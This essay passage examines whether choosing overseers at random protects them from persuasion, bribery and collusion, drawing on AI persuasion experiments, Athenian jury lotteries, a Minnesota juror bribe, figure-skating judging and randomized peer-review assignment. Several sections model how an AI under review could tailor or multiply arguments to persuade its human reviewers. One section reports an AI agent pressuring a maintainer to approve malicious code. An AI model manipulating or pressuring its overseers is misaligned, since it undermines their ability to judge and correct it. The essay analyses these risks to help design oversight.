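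The researchers then coached the debaters and, separately, limited the AI to human speed and length. Under those limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. One explanation they offer is that a person who hears more claims is more likely to hear the one they are most receptive to. If so, an AI doesn't need to know which of its arguments will convince a particular overseer, because it can make them all.

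An AI that knows its overseer could also try to persuade them gradually over a long relationship. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

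This experiment doesn't measure the targeting advantage, because Velez and colleagues did not vary how much the chatbot knew about people. Much of the difference between the open and covert conversations came from the covert chatbot having few opportunities to persuade people. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject. A reviewer reading a safety file is already paying attention to the subject the AI wants to persuade them about, so the open conversation is the closer comparison.

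The value of targeting may also depend on the issue. Velez and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Tappin and others in which even randomly chosen messages changed opinions on basic income, while opinions on an immigration policy showed a clear change only when the messages were targeted.

If most of the AI's persuasive effect works on anyone, choosing the overseer at random removes little of it, and a lab can achieve more by changing how the AI communicates with its overseers. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points and a conversation with it moved them by 9.0, so the short message had about a third less effect. In the contest with the debaters, limiting the AI's speed and length removed about 4 of its 14 points. The lab could impose both restrictions even if everyone knew who the reviewer was. But a rule that allowed only written evidence might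 achieve less if it didn't limit length, since a safety file can hold far more claims than a 200-word message.

Banning conversation also matters for random assignment, because a randomly drawn overseer who questions an AI for an hour may reveal much of what the draw was meant to hide. In the 2025 experiments, the models that had no personal information could still adapt to what people told them, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of knowing about someone before the conversation starts.

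### Bribes, threats and acquaintance

Bribery works differently because the attacker has to reach a particular person. Suppose a bribe works on 30% of people offered one, and the attacker can approach only three of the 100 people in the pool without being exposed. If the attacker knows the sole reviewer's name, the bribe succeeds 30% of the time. If a last-minute lottery picks the reviewer, the attacker has approached the right person only 3% of the time, and the chance of success falls to 0.9%. The targeting advantage is then about 29 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 for persuasion if the estimate from the 2025 experiments is right.

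Threats can fall anywhere between these cases. Someone who wants to threaten a reviewer's family has to know who the reviewer is, but a lab could frighten the whole pool at once by announcing that it will sue anyone who blocks a release. AI systems can apply pressure too. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that an AI agent had pressured the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The more such pressure depends on knowing whom to approach, the more a secret draw should help.

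Social pressure from colleagues and friends also depends on who the reviewer is. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the persuaders in their 2026 experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships. A manager who has worked with a reviewer for five years can appeal to loyalty in a way a stranger can't. Choosing the reviewer at random makes it less likely that the manager knows them so well, but in a small field the manager may know half the pool.

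Repeated contact seems to do more than personal data to make people feel close to an AI. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with an AI on five consecutive days. One group's AI remembered summaries of earlier conversations, a second group's AI had the results of a long personal questionnaire, and a third group's AI had neither. People felt closer to the AI after each session, at about the same rate in all three groups. After the first session, both groups with a personalised AI were less inclined to follow its advice than the third group.

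Drawing new reviewers for each case limits their repeated contact with human lobbyists. It does much less against an AI system that everyone in the pool already uses at work, because all 100 people can become familiar with that system at once. The lab could reduce this problem by choosing overseers who don't regularly use the model under review, although such people may be hard to find.

### Trained overseers and political volunteers

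Participants in these experiments had little reason to resist persuasion. Nobody would hold them responsible for changing their minds about school uniforms, and many of the questions had no answer they could check. A reviewer has expertise, access to evidence and a reputation to protect, so would probably be harder to persuade than a member of the public. But that would lower an AI's chances whether or not it knew who the reviewer was, and the advantage of knowing could stay the same, shrink or grow.

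There is some evidence that knowing about an issue helps people resist an AI's persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less, though these figures don't measure the AI's total effect. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. A trained reviewer with time to check the claims should do better, but one with a short deadline might not.

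An AI could, however, learn much more about a professional than six demographic facts. It could read a known reviewer's publications and past verdicts, as lawyers study the judges who will hear their case. The simplest method in the 2025 experiments was a small version of this. The model read people's own explanations of their opinions and still gained less than one point. Years of professional decisions might reveal more, such as which kinds of evidence a reviewer always checks and which they tend to trust.

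If an AI has a 30% chance of persuading an unknown overseer, a reasonable estimate is therefore that knowing who the overseer is would raise that chance by one or two percentage points in a long exchange. A gain of ten points is possible in short exchanges, or against experts with a long public record, but nobody has reliably measured one that large.

### Could an AI predict the whole pool?

The commenter who told Bridgers and colleagues that a capable AI could predict a committee's verdict raised a more basic objection. If the AI can predict how all 100 people on the lab's list will react, it may not matter which of them the lottery picks.

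Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, about five times the average gain from personal information, but made the leading commercial models only 0.6 points more persuasive. The reward model did not need anyone's name, because it had learned what tends to persuade people in general. A model that learned during training what human raters approve of may have a similar advantage.

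A random draw can still help even if the AI predicts every reviewer perfectly. Suppose the AI knows that one argument would convince 60 of the 100 reviewers and a second would convince the other 40. The two arguments contradict each other, so the safety file can contain only one of them. If the AI doesn't know who will be on the panel of three, it should use the first argument, which wins a majority 65% of the time. If it knows who the three are, it can always win, because the same argument will convince at least two of them. In this case, the better the AI is at predicting individuals, the more it gains from learning their names.

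If the two arguments are compatible, the AI can put both in the file and convince whichever reviewers are drawn. A single argument that convinces 90 of the 100 would work nearly as well, winning a majority of three 97% of the time. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how often an argument that persuades one reviewer puts off another. Caffier and colleagues' wrongly tailored appeals show that this can happen, but their AI's generic appeals avoided the problem and seemed just as persuasive as the correctly tailored ones.

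## What has choosing jurors and judges by lot achieved?

Courts have long dealt with bribes and threats, the kinds of influence that random selection should help most against. In the fourth century BC, Athens chose its jurors by lot on the morning of the trial and they gave their verdict the same day, which left very little time to bribe them.

### A new jury every morning

*The Athenian Constitution*, written by Aristotle or possibly one of his students, describes in detail how Athens chose jurors by lot. Citizens over thirty could serve unless they owed money to the state or had lost their civil rights. Each juror owned a boxwood ticket with his name and one of ten letters on it. The letters divided the jurors in each of the city's ten tribes into ten sections of similar size.

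Men who wanted to serve went to their tribe's entrance and dropped their tickets into ten chests, one for each letter. A magistrate drew one ticket from each chest, and its owner hung up the tickets from that chest in a column. The city chose him by lot too, because a permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the results.

Each tribe had two allotment machines, which older translations call "rooms". The tickets hung in the machine, a slab with five columns of slots and a tube for black and white dice. The magistrate drew one die for each row of five tickets. All five men in the row served if the die was white and went home if it was black. If a machine held 100 tickets in 20 rows and the courts needed 30 of those men, the magistrate would put in six white dice and 14 black ones.

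A second lottery assigned each juror to a court. He drew a counter marked with a court's letter and showed it to the magistrate, who put the juror's ticket in that court's chest. An attendant then gave the juror a staff in the court's colour, which would expose him if he went into a different one. Aristotle explains that this stopped anyone from packing a court with jurors of his choice. Once the courts were full, further lotteries assigned the presiding magistrates and picked the jurors who would run the water clock and count the votes.

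Most courts had 500 jurors, and the most important cases had 1,500. Their size was itself a strong protection. An attacker who had bribed 40% of a large pool would have less than a one in 200,000 chance of controlling a court of 500, compared with a 28% chance of controlling the panel of seven in the earlier table.

The vote was also secret. Each juror received two brass ballots, one with a pierced stem for the plaintiff and one with a solid stem for the defendant. He covered the stems with his fingers, then dropped the ballot that counted into a brass urn and the other into a wooden one. A litigant who had promised to pay for a juror's vote couldn't see how the juror voted.

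Athens had good reason to take these precautions. Aristotle reports that local districts used to sell the offices that the city filled by lot from among their members, so the city began to draw most of those officials from the whole tribe. He also names the general Anytus as the first man to bribe an Athenian jury. He explains what many of the precautions were for, but doesn't report whether bribery became rarer after the city adopted them.

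### Narrow questions for random juries

Bagg uses this history to argue that lotteries suit oversight better than lawmaking. He borrows the political theorist Peter Stone's point that any method that allows people to be chosen for good reasons also allows them to be chosen for bad ones. A minister who appoints an inspector can pick the most competent candidate or the most obliging one. A lottery can't favour either, so it makes sense only where the harm from bad reasons would outweigh the benefit from good ones.

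In Bagg's account, powerful interests capture ordinary officials in three ways. They influence who gets the job, they promise to help or threaten to harm the official's later career, and they benefit from assumptions that the whole political class shares. People drawn by lot for a short task mostly escape all three. A company could still offer them cash or threaten them, but Bagg thinks these crude methods are much easier to police than the prospect of a well-paid job.

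Once people are chosen by lot, the main danger comes from whoever prepares them for the work. Bagg argues that lawmakers must weigh many issues against one another, a skill that would take even gifted beginners years to learn. Those who train the beginners and set their agenda would have great influence over their decisions. Shorter terms would make the lawmakers depend more on their trainers, while longer terms would give them time to form factions and build political careers.

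Supporters of a randomly chosen legislature have several answers to this. Alexander Guerrero proposes a separate legislature for each issue, so that members need to learn only one subject. Bagg objects that somebody would still have to divide up the issues and decide which ones deserve scarce money, probably out of public view. Other supporters want to pair a randomly chosen chamber with an elected one, so that political parties would set the agenda in the open. This is the stronger answer, and Bagg accepts that it would be an improvement, especially if the random chamber mainly checked the elected one. He still expects its members to rely on the parties' judgement, because deciding whether a law is wise means understanding how it fits with many others.

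Supporters could also say that a legislature chosen by lot would achieve enough to justify a greater risk. Bagg replies that this confuses two kinds of risk. A bold reformer may reasonably accept the risk that a reform will fail while it is being introduced. But the manipulation Bagg fears would continue after the reform had been successfully introduced, and would cancel much of its benefit.

His alternative, the citizen oversight jury, would sit for a few days or weeks and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials favoured a private company at the public's expense. Service would be compulsory, so that the jury didn't consist of volunteers. Advocates for each side would present the evidence, and the challengers would have to meet a stated standard of proof. The law might require proof beyond reasonable doubt that a defence contractor manipulated officials, but for a merger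 it might require only proof of harm to the public. An outside group could request a jury, or every contract above a certain value could go to one automatically. Depending on the law, the jury could overturn the decision or only send it for further review.

Bagg worries most that another body with a veto would block useful reforms. His design also needs advocates of similar ability. If a company's lawyers are far better than its challengers', every possible jury will hear the same lopsided case, and choosing jurors at random won't correct the imbalance. A narrow question, such as whether an AI lab followed its own release rules, at least gives jurors something definite to check. Bagg argues that the juries are worth testing, but he has no results from a test.

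### A bag of cash for Juror 52

A recent case in Minnesota shows what can go wrong after jurors are drawn by lot. In April 2024, seven people went on trial in Minneapolis, accused of stealing more than $40 million from programmes that paid for children's meals during the pandemic. American courts summon possible jurors at random, and the judge and lawyers then question them and exclude some. The court had not made the jurors' names public, but Karnowski (2024) reported in *Bag of $120,000 left as bribe for juror* that the defendants had access to the list of names.

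Prosecutors said the plotters smuggled jurors' names out of the courthouse in a water bottle, according to MPR News' *New Feeding Our Future charges* (2024). They chose a woman known in court as Juror 52 because they believed she was the youngest juror and the only one who wasn't white. The IRS's *Fifth juror bribery defendant pleads guilty* (2025) describes how they found her home address and details of her family online, partly through her Facebook account. They then gave an accomplice, Ladan Ali, a photo of the juror's car and a map of the garage where she parked.

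Verdicts in American federal courts must be unanimous, so one bribed juror can prevent a conviction but needs the other eleven to agree to an acquittal. The plotters therefore also wrote arguments for Juror 52 to use on the other jurors.

Ali falsely told the plotters that she had met the juror in a bar and that the juror wanted $500,000. They gave her $200,000, and she kept $80,000 of it. On 2 June, the night before the jury began deliberating, she left the remaining $120,000 in a gift bag with the juror's father-in-law. Juror 52 called the police when she got home.

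The plotters couldn't check what the juror would accept. Ortner and Chassang want institutions to create this kind of uncertainty on purpose. In this case, the uncertainty cost the plotters money but didn't deter them.

The next morning, Judge Nancy Brasel replaced Juror 52 with an alternate, a spare juror who had heard the same evidence. She questioned the other 17 jurors and alternates, and none reported improper contact, according to Fortune (2024). She also ordered the defendants to hand over their phones and had all seven taken into custody before anyone knew which of them were involved. The lead defendant, Abdiaziz Farah, wiped his phone before surrendering it.

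Brasel then kept the jury away from outside contact while it deliberated. When one juror phoned home to explain this, a relative asked whether it was because of the bribe, and Brasel replaced that juror too. In MPR News' *Feeding Our Future juror describes deliberations, bribery shock* (2026), another juror said he learned of the bribe only after the verdict. The jury convicted five defendants and acquitted two, one of whom, Said Farah, had helped collect the cash.

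Five people, including Said Farah, later pleaded guilty to taking part in the bribery plot. MPR News' *Final defendant sentenced in Feeding Our Future jury bribery plot* (2026) reports sentences ranging from four years for Ali to ten years for Abdiaziz Farah, to be served after his 28-year fraud sentence. Said Farah received six and a half years for trying to bribe the jury that acquitted him.

The draw kept the plotters from knowing whom to bribe only until the court had chosen its jury. They then had about six weeks to bribe a juror, whereas an Athenian litigant had a few hours. The plot failed because the juror was honest. If she had kept the money, the bribe might never have been discovered, so we can't judge from the known cases how often bribery works. The chief federal prosecutor in Minnesota said that he had last worried about juror bribery 30 years earlier, in New York mafia cases,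 which suggests that it is rare or rarely discovered.

An attacker may try to influence jurors before the jury is chosen. In a 2015 Alabama case that MPR News also describes, a defendant's employee contacted the wife of a prospective juror before and during jury selection.

### Hotels and hidden names

Sequestration means keeping jurors together, usually in a hotel, and restricting their contact with other people until they reach a verdict. Courts seldom do it because of the inconvenience and the hotel bills, according to the Star Tribune's *Feeding Our Future attempted bribery case could affect other trials in Minnesota*. Brasel's jury deliberated for only a few days, but sequestering it from the start would have confined 18 people for more than a month, and the plotters could still have approached their families.

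A court can also use an anonymous jury, withholding the jurors' names from the public and sometimes from the defendants and lawyers. The Star Tribune notes that this can backfire, because lawyers may lack personal details that would reveal a juror's bias. For example, a defence lawyer who knows a juror only by number might not discover that her brother works for the defendant's main competitor, and so might not ask the judge to remove her.

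For the second trial over the same fraud, in 2025, Brasel let defendants read the jurors' questionnaires on paper and take notes, but they had to give the notes to their lawyers before leaving the courthouse, as MPR News' *After juror bribe attempt, judge tightens security* (2025) reports. They also had to lock their phones in pouches while the court was in session. These rules make it harder to copy a list of jurors, but a defendant could still memorise a name.

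### Why figure skating hid its judges' marks

International figure skating tried a different kind of secrecy. Until 2002, a skater won if five of the nine judges ranked them first. At that year's Winter Olympics, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to put a Russian pair first. The French judge said her national federation had pressed her to support the Russians in return for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, though she later took this back.

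The following season, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark and began dropping some judges' marks at random before calculating the result. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, explains that the union wanted to disrupt deals between judges. Secret marks let a judge break a deal without the others finding out, and the random drop meant that a group of judges needed more members to be sure of controlling a result.

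The random drop also makes the secrecy more effective. If every mark counted, a group just large enough to win would know from a defeat that one of its members had probably cheated, but when some marks are dropped at random, the defeat might be bad luck. The union introduced both changes in the same season, so nobody can separate their effects.

A simple example shows how the drop could change medals. Suppose seven of twelve judges prefer one pair by a point, and the other five prefer a second pair by the same margin. The first pair should win. If the system drops three judges and all three come from the seven, the second pair wins by five judges to four. This happens 16% of the time, whether the seven judges are honest or have made a deal. A corrupt group of six, which could only tie if every mark counted, would win half the time. (The real rules also removed the highest and lowest remaining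 marks, which the example ignores.)

Zitzewitz cites the 2006 World Championships, where the pairs who won silver and bronze would have swapped places if all the judges' marks had counted. Critics also feared that whoever designed the software could manipulate the draw.

### Did the secrecy reduce favouritism?

Zitzewitz compared the marks that the same skaters received with and without a judge from their own country on the panel, adjusting for differences between events and for the advantage of skating at or near home. The remaining difference in marks includes both that judge's favouritism and any extra marks other judges gave as part of a trade.

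In 16 events before the reform, having a compatriot on the panel was worth 0.053 points on a total mark that averaged about 9.2. In 23 events with secret marks but the same scoring scale, it was worth 0.064 points, about 20% more. This increase was not statistically significant, and the two estimates are so uncertain that the true advantage could have disappeared or tripled.

The union then introduced a more complicated scoring system, which gave fixed values to jumps and spins according to their difficulty. Zitzewitz examined 107 events under that system, up to the 2008–9 season. To compare the systems, he divided the compatriot advantage by the standard deviation of marks between skaters in a round. The result was 4.3% before the reform, 5.2% with secret marks and 5.1% under the new system.

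The 107 events provide better evidence that favouritism survived than that it grew. Skaters with a compatriot on the panel got higher marks where judges used discretion. They didn't get higher marks for the fixed difficulty of their programmes or lose fewer points for obvious faults such as falls, so they probably weren't just skating better on those days. Skaters also seemed to gain a little when a compatriot judged a different discipline at the same event, as one would expect if judges were still trading votes.

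Zitzewitz argues that even an unchanged advantage would count against the reform, because the average panel had grown from about eight judges to eleven, which should have diluted each judge's influence. He can't tell from his data which marks were correct, however, and a compatriot judge might sometimes have offset other judges' prejudice.

The reform also left national federations in charge of choosing the judges. The union or the host country chose which countries would supply a judge, and each country's federation then picked one. Zitzewitz had found that skating federations tended to pick judges with a strong record of favouring their compatriots. In ski jumping, a central body chose the judges and tended to pick those who had favoured their compatriots least. If a panel's judges are partisan, the marks left after three are dropped at random still come from partisan judges.

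The federations also knew which judges to pressure, because they had chosen them. Secret marks made it harder to check whether a judge had obeyed, but a judge who already wanted to help a compatriot didn't need checking. Skating therefore shows that hiding marks and dropping some at random are not enough when interested parties choose the judges. It provides little evidence about a last-minute draw from a well-chosen pool.

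### Secrecy also protects bad judges

Before the reform, a journalist or a rival federation could compare a judge's marks with everyone else's and show that the judge was biased, but afterwards only the union could. It promised to monitor the judges closely, but Zitzewitz concludes that its monitoring didn't work well enough to make up for the loss of outside scrutiny. He points out that many outsiders can check one another's findings, while a single internal monitor can be captured too. The American skating association agreed that outsiders should be able to check, and kept publishing each judge's marks at its national competitions. The international union had already given up the random drop when it voted in 2016 to make judges' marks public again.

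Zitzewitz recommends publishing more data, in a form that outsiders can easily use. Someone who has made a deal with a judge needs to look up only one mark, but someone testing for bias needs thousands. Zitzewitz had to extract the marks he used from web pages and PDF files. An easy-to-use dataset would therefore help people who test for bias far more than people who make deals with judges.

An institution could also keep its overseers' names secret until they have decided, then publish both names and votes. This would prevent bribes that must be agreed with a particular overseer beforehand, and outsiders could still check the votes for bias. But a company could then see whom to reward or punish, which the Athenian ballot was designed to prevent. Publishing the votes makes more sense when the main danger is the overseers' own bias, and keeping them secret makes more sense when it is pressure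 from someone powerful.

Publishing individual votes is also less useful when each overseer serves rarely. Zitzewitz estimates that bias as large as skating judges' can be detected after 20 to 25 performances, which a judge can see at a single event. At the invented lab, where each reviewer has a 3% chance of serving on each case, the average reviewer would judge 20 cases out of about 670. The lab could find biased reviewers sooner by asking everyone in the pool to judge the same old cases.

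## Does random assignment of reviewers stop collusion in peer review?

The Athenian lotteries treated every juror as able to judge any case, but most reviewers at a scientific conference know too little about most of the papers. Conferences therefore need a lottery that favours reviewers who understand the paper. Computer scientists have designed several since 2020, and some large conferences have used them.

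The attacker is also different. The Minnesota defendants looked for a juror to bribe, whereas a dishonest conference reviewer tries to get a particular paper, often because its author has promised a favour in return. Many authors at computer science conferences are also reviewers, so they have favours to trade.

### How reviewers get the papers they want

Large conferences have too many papers to match by hand. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, describe how AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, matched 8,450 papers with 3,145 senior reviewers in 2022. A computer gave every possible pairing of a reviewer and a paper a similarity score, based on three things: how closely the paper's text resembled the reviewer's past work (T), how well their subject areas matched (K), and the reviewer's bid (B), which states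 how much they want to review the paper. The basic formula was

similarity = (0.75T + 0.25K)^(1/B)

where B was 1 for no bid, 2.5 for "willing", 4 for "eager" and 0.05 for "not willing". If T and K are both 0.4, the similarity is 0.40 without a bid and 0.80 with an eager one. The eager reviewer therefore outranks someone who scores 0.7 on both and hasn't bid. Conferences usually choose the assignment with the highest total similarity, while giving each paper enough reviewers, limiting each reviewer's workload and avoiding declared conflicts of interest.

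Reviewers give up nothing by bidding for a paper, and nobody can check whether their interest is genuine. In a collusion ring, reviewers bid for one another's papers and then praise them. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a report of one such ring, whose members had broken a computing conference's conflict-of-interest rules. In torpedo reviewing, which doesn't require a partner, a reviewer bids for a paper they want to reject, perhaps because it competes with their own work.

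Jecmen and colleagues tested how much a dishonest bid could achieve. They added simulated bids to text similarities from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewer whose past work was the eighth-closest match to a paper never got it without bidding, but could get it every time by bidding dishonestly. Even the hundredth-closest match succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

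### A lottery with a ceiling

Jecmen and colleagues proposed that organisers set a ceiling, Q, on the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. Instead of a yes or no for each pairing, their algorithm first works out a probability. It maximises the expected total similarity, which is

the sum of S × F over every pairing of a reviewer and a paper

where S is the pairing's similarity and F its probability. Each paper's probabilities must add up to the number of reviewers it needs, each reviewer's must add up to no more than that person's workload limit, and no single probability may exceed Q. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even when it has millions of unknowns.

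Suppose three reviewers must each take one of three papers. The table gives the similarity of each pairing, followed by its probability in the best lottery when Q is 50%.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A | 0.9 (50%) | 0.3 (0%) | 0.2 (50%) |
| Reviewer B | 0.6 (50%) | 0.8 (50%) | 0.4 (0%) |
| Reviewer C | 0.2 (0%) | 0.5 (50%) | 0.7 (50%) |

The best fixed assignment gives paper 1 to A, paper 2 to B and paper 3 to C, for a total similarity of 2.4. The lottery's total averages 1.85.

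The algorithm then has to turn the probabilities into an assignment. Deciding each pairing independently could leave paper 1 with two reviewers or none, so the algorithm looks for a loop of undecided pairings and adjusts them together. If reviewer A becomes more likely to get paper 1, B must become less likely to get it and more likely to get paper 2. C then becomes less likely to get paper 2 and more likely to get paper 3, and A becomes less likely to get paper 3. The algorithm shifts probability around the loop in a randomly chosen direction until at least one pairing becomes certain or impossible, and repeats the process until it has settled every pairing. It sets the odds of each direction so that each pairing's overall chance of being chosen equals its original probability.

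In the example, a coin toss chooses between two assignments. Heads gives the best one, which scores 2.4. Tails gives paper 1 to B, paper 2 to C and paper 3 to A, which scores 1.3. A reviewer who has promised to praise paper 1 now has at most a 50% chance of being assigned it, however they bid.

The lottery loses 23% of the similarity because no reviewer in the example has a good substitute. If each reviewer had a colleague whose similarities were all 0.05 lower, the lottery could choose between the two for each paper and would average 2.325, or 97% of the best score.

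A large conference is more like this second case. On the ICLR 2018 data, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, Jecmen and colleagues kept 90.8% of the best total similarity with a 50% ceiling. They assumed that each paper needed three reviews and each reviewer could write up to six, which gave them more than five times the reviewing capacity they needed. But at a small conference with 24 reviewers, a 10% ceiling would give each paper at most 2.4 reviews on average, so no lottery could guarantee every paper three.

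The invented AI lab could face the same shortage. If only six of the 100 people on its list understand a model's biological risks, and the lab draws a panel of three from those six, each has a 50% chance of serving, compared with 3% when the lab draws from the whole list. Someone who bribed two of the six would capture a majority of the panel in one draw out of five, compared with one in 1,650 for two people bribed on the whole list. The protection depends on how many people are competent to judge the case, which may be far fewer than the number on the list.

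The ceiling also applies to only one conference at a time. Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, and a partner with a 50% chance of being assigned the paper at each conference has a 75% chance of getting it at least once in two attempts.

The lottery also helps keep reviewers anonymous when a conference publishes its data. If the organisers release the similarity scores and use a fixed assignment, anyone can repeat the calculation to work out who reviewed which paper. With a 50% ceiling, no one can use the calculation to identify a reviewer with more than 50% confidence.

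### Keeping allies off the same paper

When a paper has three reviewers, the two honest ones can usually overrule a dishonest one. Two dishonest reviewers are much more dangerous, and limiting each person's chance of being assigned a paper doesn't control how often two allies are assigned it together. If each ally has a 50% chance of getting the paper, they might never review it together, or they might do so half the time.

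Jecmen and colleagues therefore considered letting organisers limit the chance that any two reviewers get the same paper. They proved that finding the best lottery under arbitrary limits is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. But the problem becomes manageable if organisers divide reviewers into groups, such as by university, and allow each paper at most one reviewer from each group. The group members' probabilities of getting a given paper must then add up to no more than 100%. The sampling step also changes so that when one member's probability rises, another's in the same group falls wherever possible.

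On the ICLR 2018 data, with reviewers divided into groups of 15, this restriction caused no loss beyond that from the 50% ceiling. Even with three groups of 811, the algorithm kept 99.1% of what the ceiling alone allowed. However, the data didn't include the reviewers' employers, so the researchers assigned reviewers to groups at random. Universities often employ several experts on the same subject, and separating them could cause a larger loss.

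### How much expertise the lottery cost

OpenReview, a website that many conferences use to manage their reviews, has offered the capped lottery since 2021. AAAI used it in 2022 and 2023. A similarity score is only a guess at how well someone will review a paper, so a 9% loss of similarity need not mean a 9% loss of review quality.

Saveski and colleagues used the lottery's randomness to estimate the loss. They studied AAAI 2022, which set the ceiling at 52%, and a 2021 workshop on data privacy with 95 papers, 35 reviewers and a 50% ceiling. Reviewers had rated their own expertise on each paper they reviewed. The lottery had produced some pairings that a fixed assignment would have made and some that it wouldn't, so the researchers could estimate what the fixed assignment would have achieved.

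They did this by weighting each review by the probability of its pairing under the alternative method divided by its probability under the lottery. If a pairing had a 50% chance in the lottery but would be certain under a fixed assignment, its review counts twice, because it also stands in for a similar review that the lottery happened not to produce. If the fixed assignment would never have made the pairing, the review gets zero weight. Some pairings in the alternative assignments could not have occurred in the lottery. For these, the researchers calculated a range of plausible ratings, for example by assuming that a reviewer with a better match on every measure would have at least as much expertise.

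At the workshop, reviewers' average expertise would have been about the same under most of the higher ceilings, including no ceiling. At AAAI, ceilings of 60% or more would have raised it only slightly. The lottery therefore seems to have lowered reviewers' expertise much less than the similarity scores suggested.

This evidence concerns the reviewers' own opinion of their expertise. It can't show whether the papers would have received the same verdicts, since equally expert reviewers often disagree. Authors also had to trust that the organisers ran the draw fairly and only once.

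The study is also relevant to how much conferences should rely on bids. At the workshop, text similarity and bids each counted for half of the score. Raising the weight on text to between 75% and 90% would have produced significantly more expert reviews and made dishonest bids less powerful. But at AAAI, some evidence indicated that giving more weight to positive bids would slightly increase expertise, so organisers may sometimes have to choose between expertise and security.

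### Making better use of the randomness

The capped lottery can leave some papers less protected than they need to be. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) give an example with three papers and three equally good reviewers, one per paper. Under a 50% ceiling, giving two reviewers a half chance at each paper scores the same as giving all three a one-third chance. Linear-program solvers tend to return the first solution. A colluder might then have a 50% chance of getting the target paper, when it could have been 33% without reducing the quality of the assignment.

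Their solution, perturbed maximisation, gives each extra bit of probability on a pairing a little less value than the last. It replaces the probability x in the sum with a curved function, such as x − 0.1x². If the three reviewers all have a similarity of 1, giving two of them a one-half chance each contributes 2 × (0.5 − 0.025) = 0.95 for each paper, while giving all three a one-third chance contributes about 0.967. The algorithm therefore spreads the chances evenly. When the reviewers' similarities differ, it balances the gain from spreading against the loss of similarity.

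Xu and colleagues tested this on bids from a 2015 conference on AI agents. At each level of total similarity, the highest probability of any pairing was the same as with the capped lottery, and the probabilities below it were more even. On the ICLR 2018 data, the more even spread raised the highest probability by two percentage points. The method can't create substitute reviewers. When the researchers kept 95% of the maximum total similarity on the ICLR data, each paper's most likely reviewer still had an 87% chance of being assigned it, on average.

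A more recent method, RAMP, adds explicit penalties for suspicious combinations of reviewers. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, penalise assignments that put past co-authors on the same paper or let two people who bid for each other's papers review them. They also reward assignments that draw a paper's reviewers from different regions. They compared RAMP with earlier methods on an invented conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers:

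| Method | Similarity kept | Pairs of co-authors reviewing the same paper | Pairs who bid for and got each other's papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best fixed assignment | 100% | 163 | 86 |
| Capped lottery | 99.9% | 172 | 86 |
| Perturbed maximisation | 98.0% | 150 | 117 |
| RAMP | 97.4% | 21 | 1 |
| Fixed assignment with strict rules | 98.5% | 0 | 0 |

The two older lotteries did little to separate co-authors or prevent mutual reviews, and perturbed maximisation produced more mutual reviews than the fixed assignment. A lottery that doesn't account for a relationship will sometimes pair the two people by chance, so RAMP's sampling step takes relationships into account too. When the researchers replaced that step with ordinary sampling, the number of co-author pairs rose from 26 to 199.

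The strict rules did even better on both measures, but they took almost five hours to compute, compared with 18 minutes for RAMP. They also left the assignment predictable, whereas RAMP gave each paper an average of 27 possible reviewers. However, all three lotteries in the test had a ceiling of 90%, so a colluder could still have been very likely to get a chosen paper. A 50% ceiling would have lowered similarity further.

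Cui and colleagues report that NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, used the curved function x − 0.1x² in 2024 and 2025.

### Partners who can't check up on each other

Colluders don't have to know each other beforehand. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in which reviewers invite strangers to bid on each other's papers and exchange high scores. Banning co-authors from reviewing together doesn't prevent these partnerships, because the partners have no recorded connection.

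Deals between reviewers to praise each other's papers should fail. Suppose Ann and Ben make such a deal, and Ann is assigned Ben's paper. Her review won't change what Ben writes about her paper, and a dishonest review takes effort and could get her punished, so she is better off writing an honest one. Ben can reason the same way, and if each expects the other to break the deal, neither has a reason to make it.

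Xing and Brian argue that people make these deals anyway because they expect to interact again. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, so they will know if they didn't get the promised praise. The next major deadline is only two or three months away, and members of the online group remember who cheated.

But Ben can't see whether Ann bid for his paper. If she isn't assigned to it, she may have bid and been unlucky, or she may never have bid. Ben needs a rule for when to give up on her, such as after she isn't assigned to three of his papers in a row.

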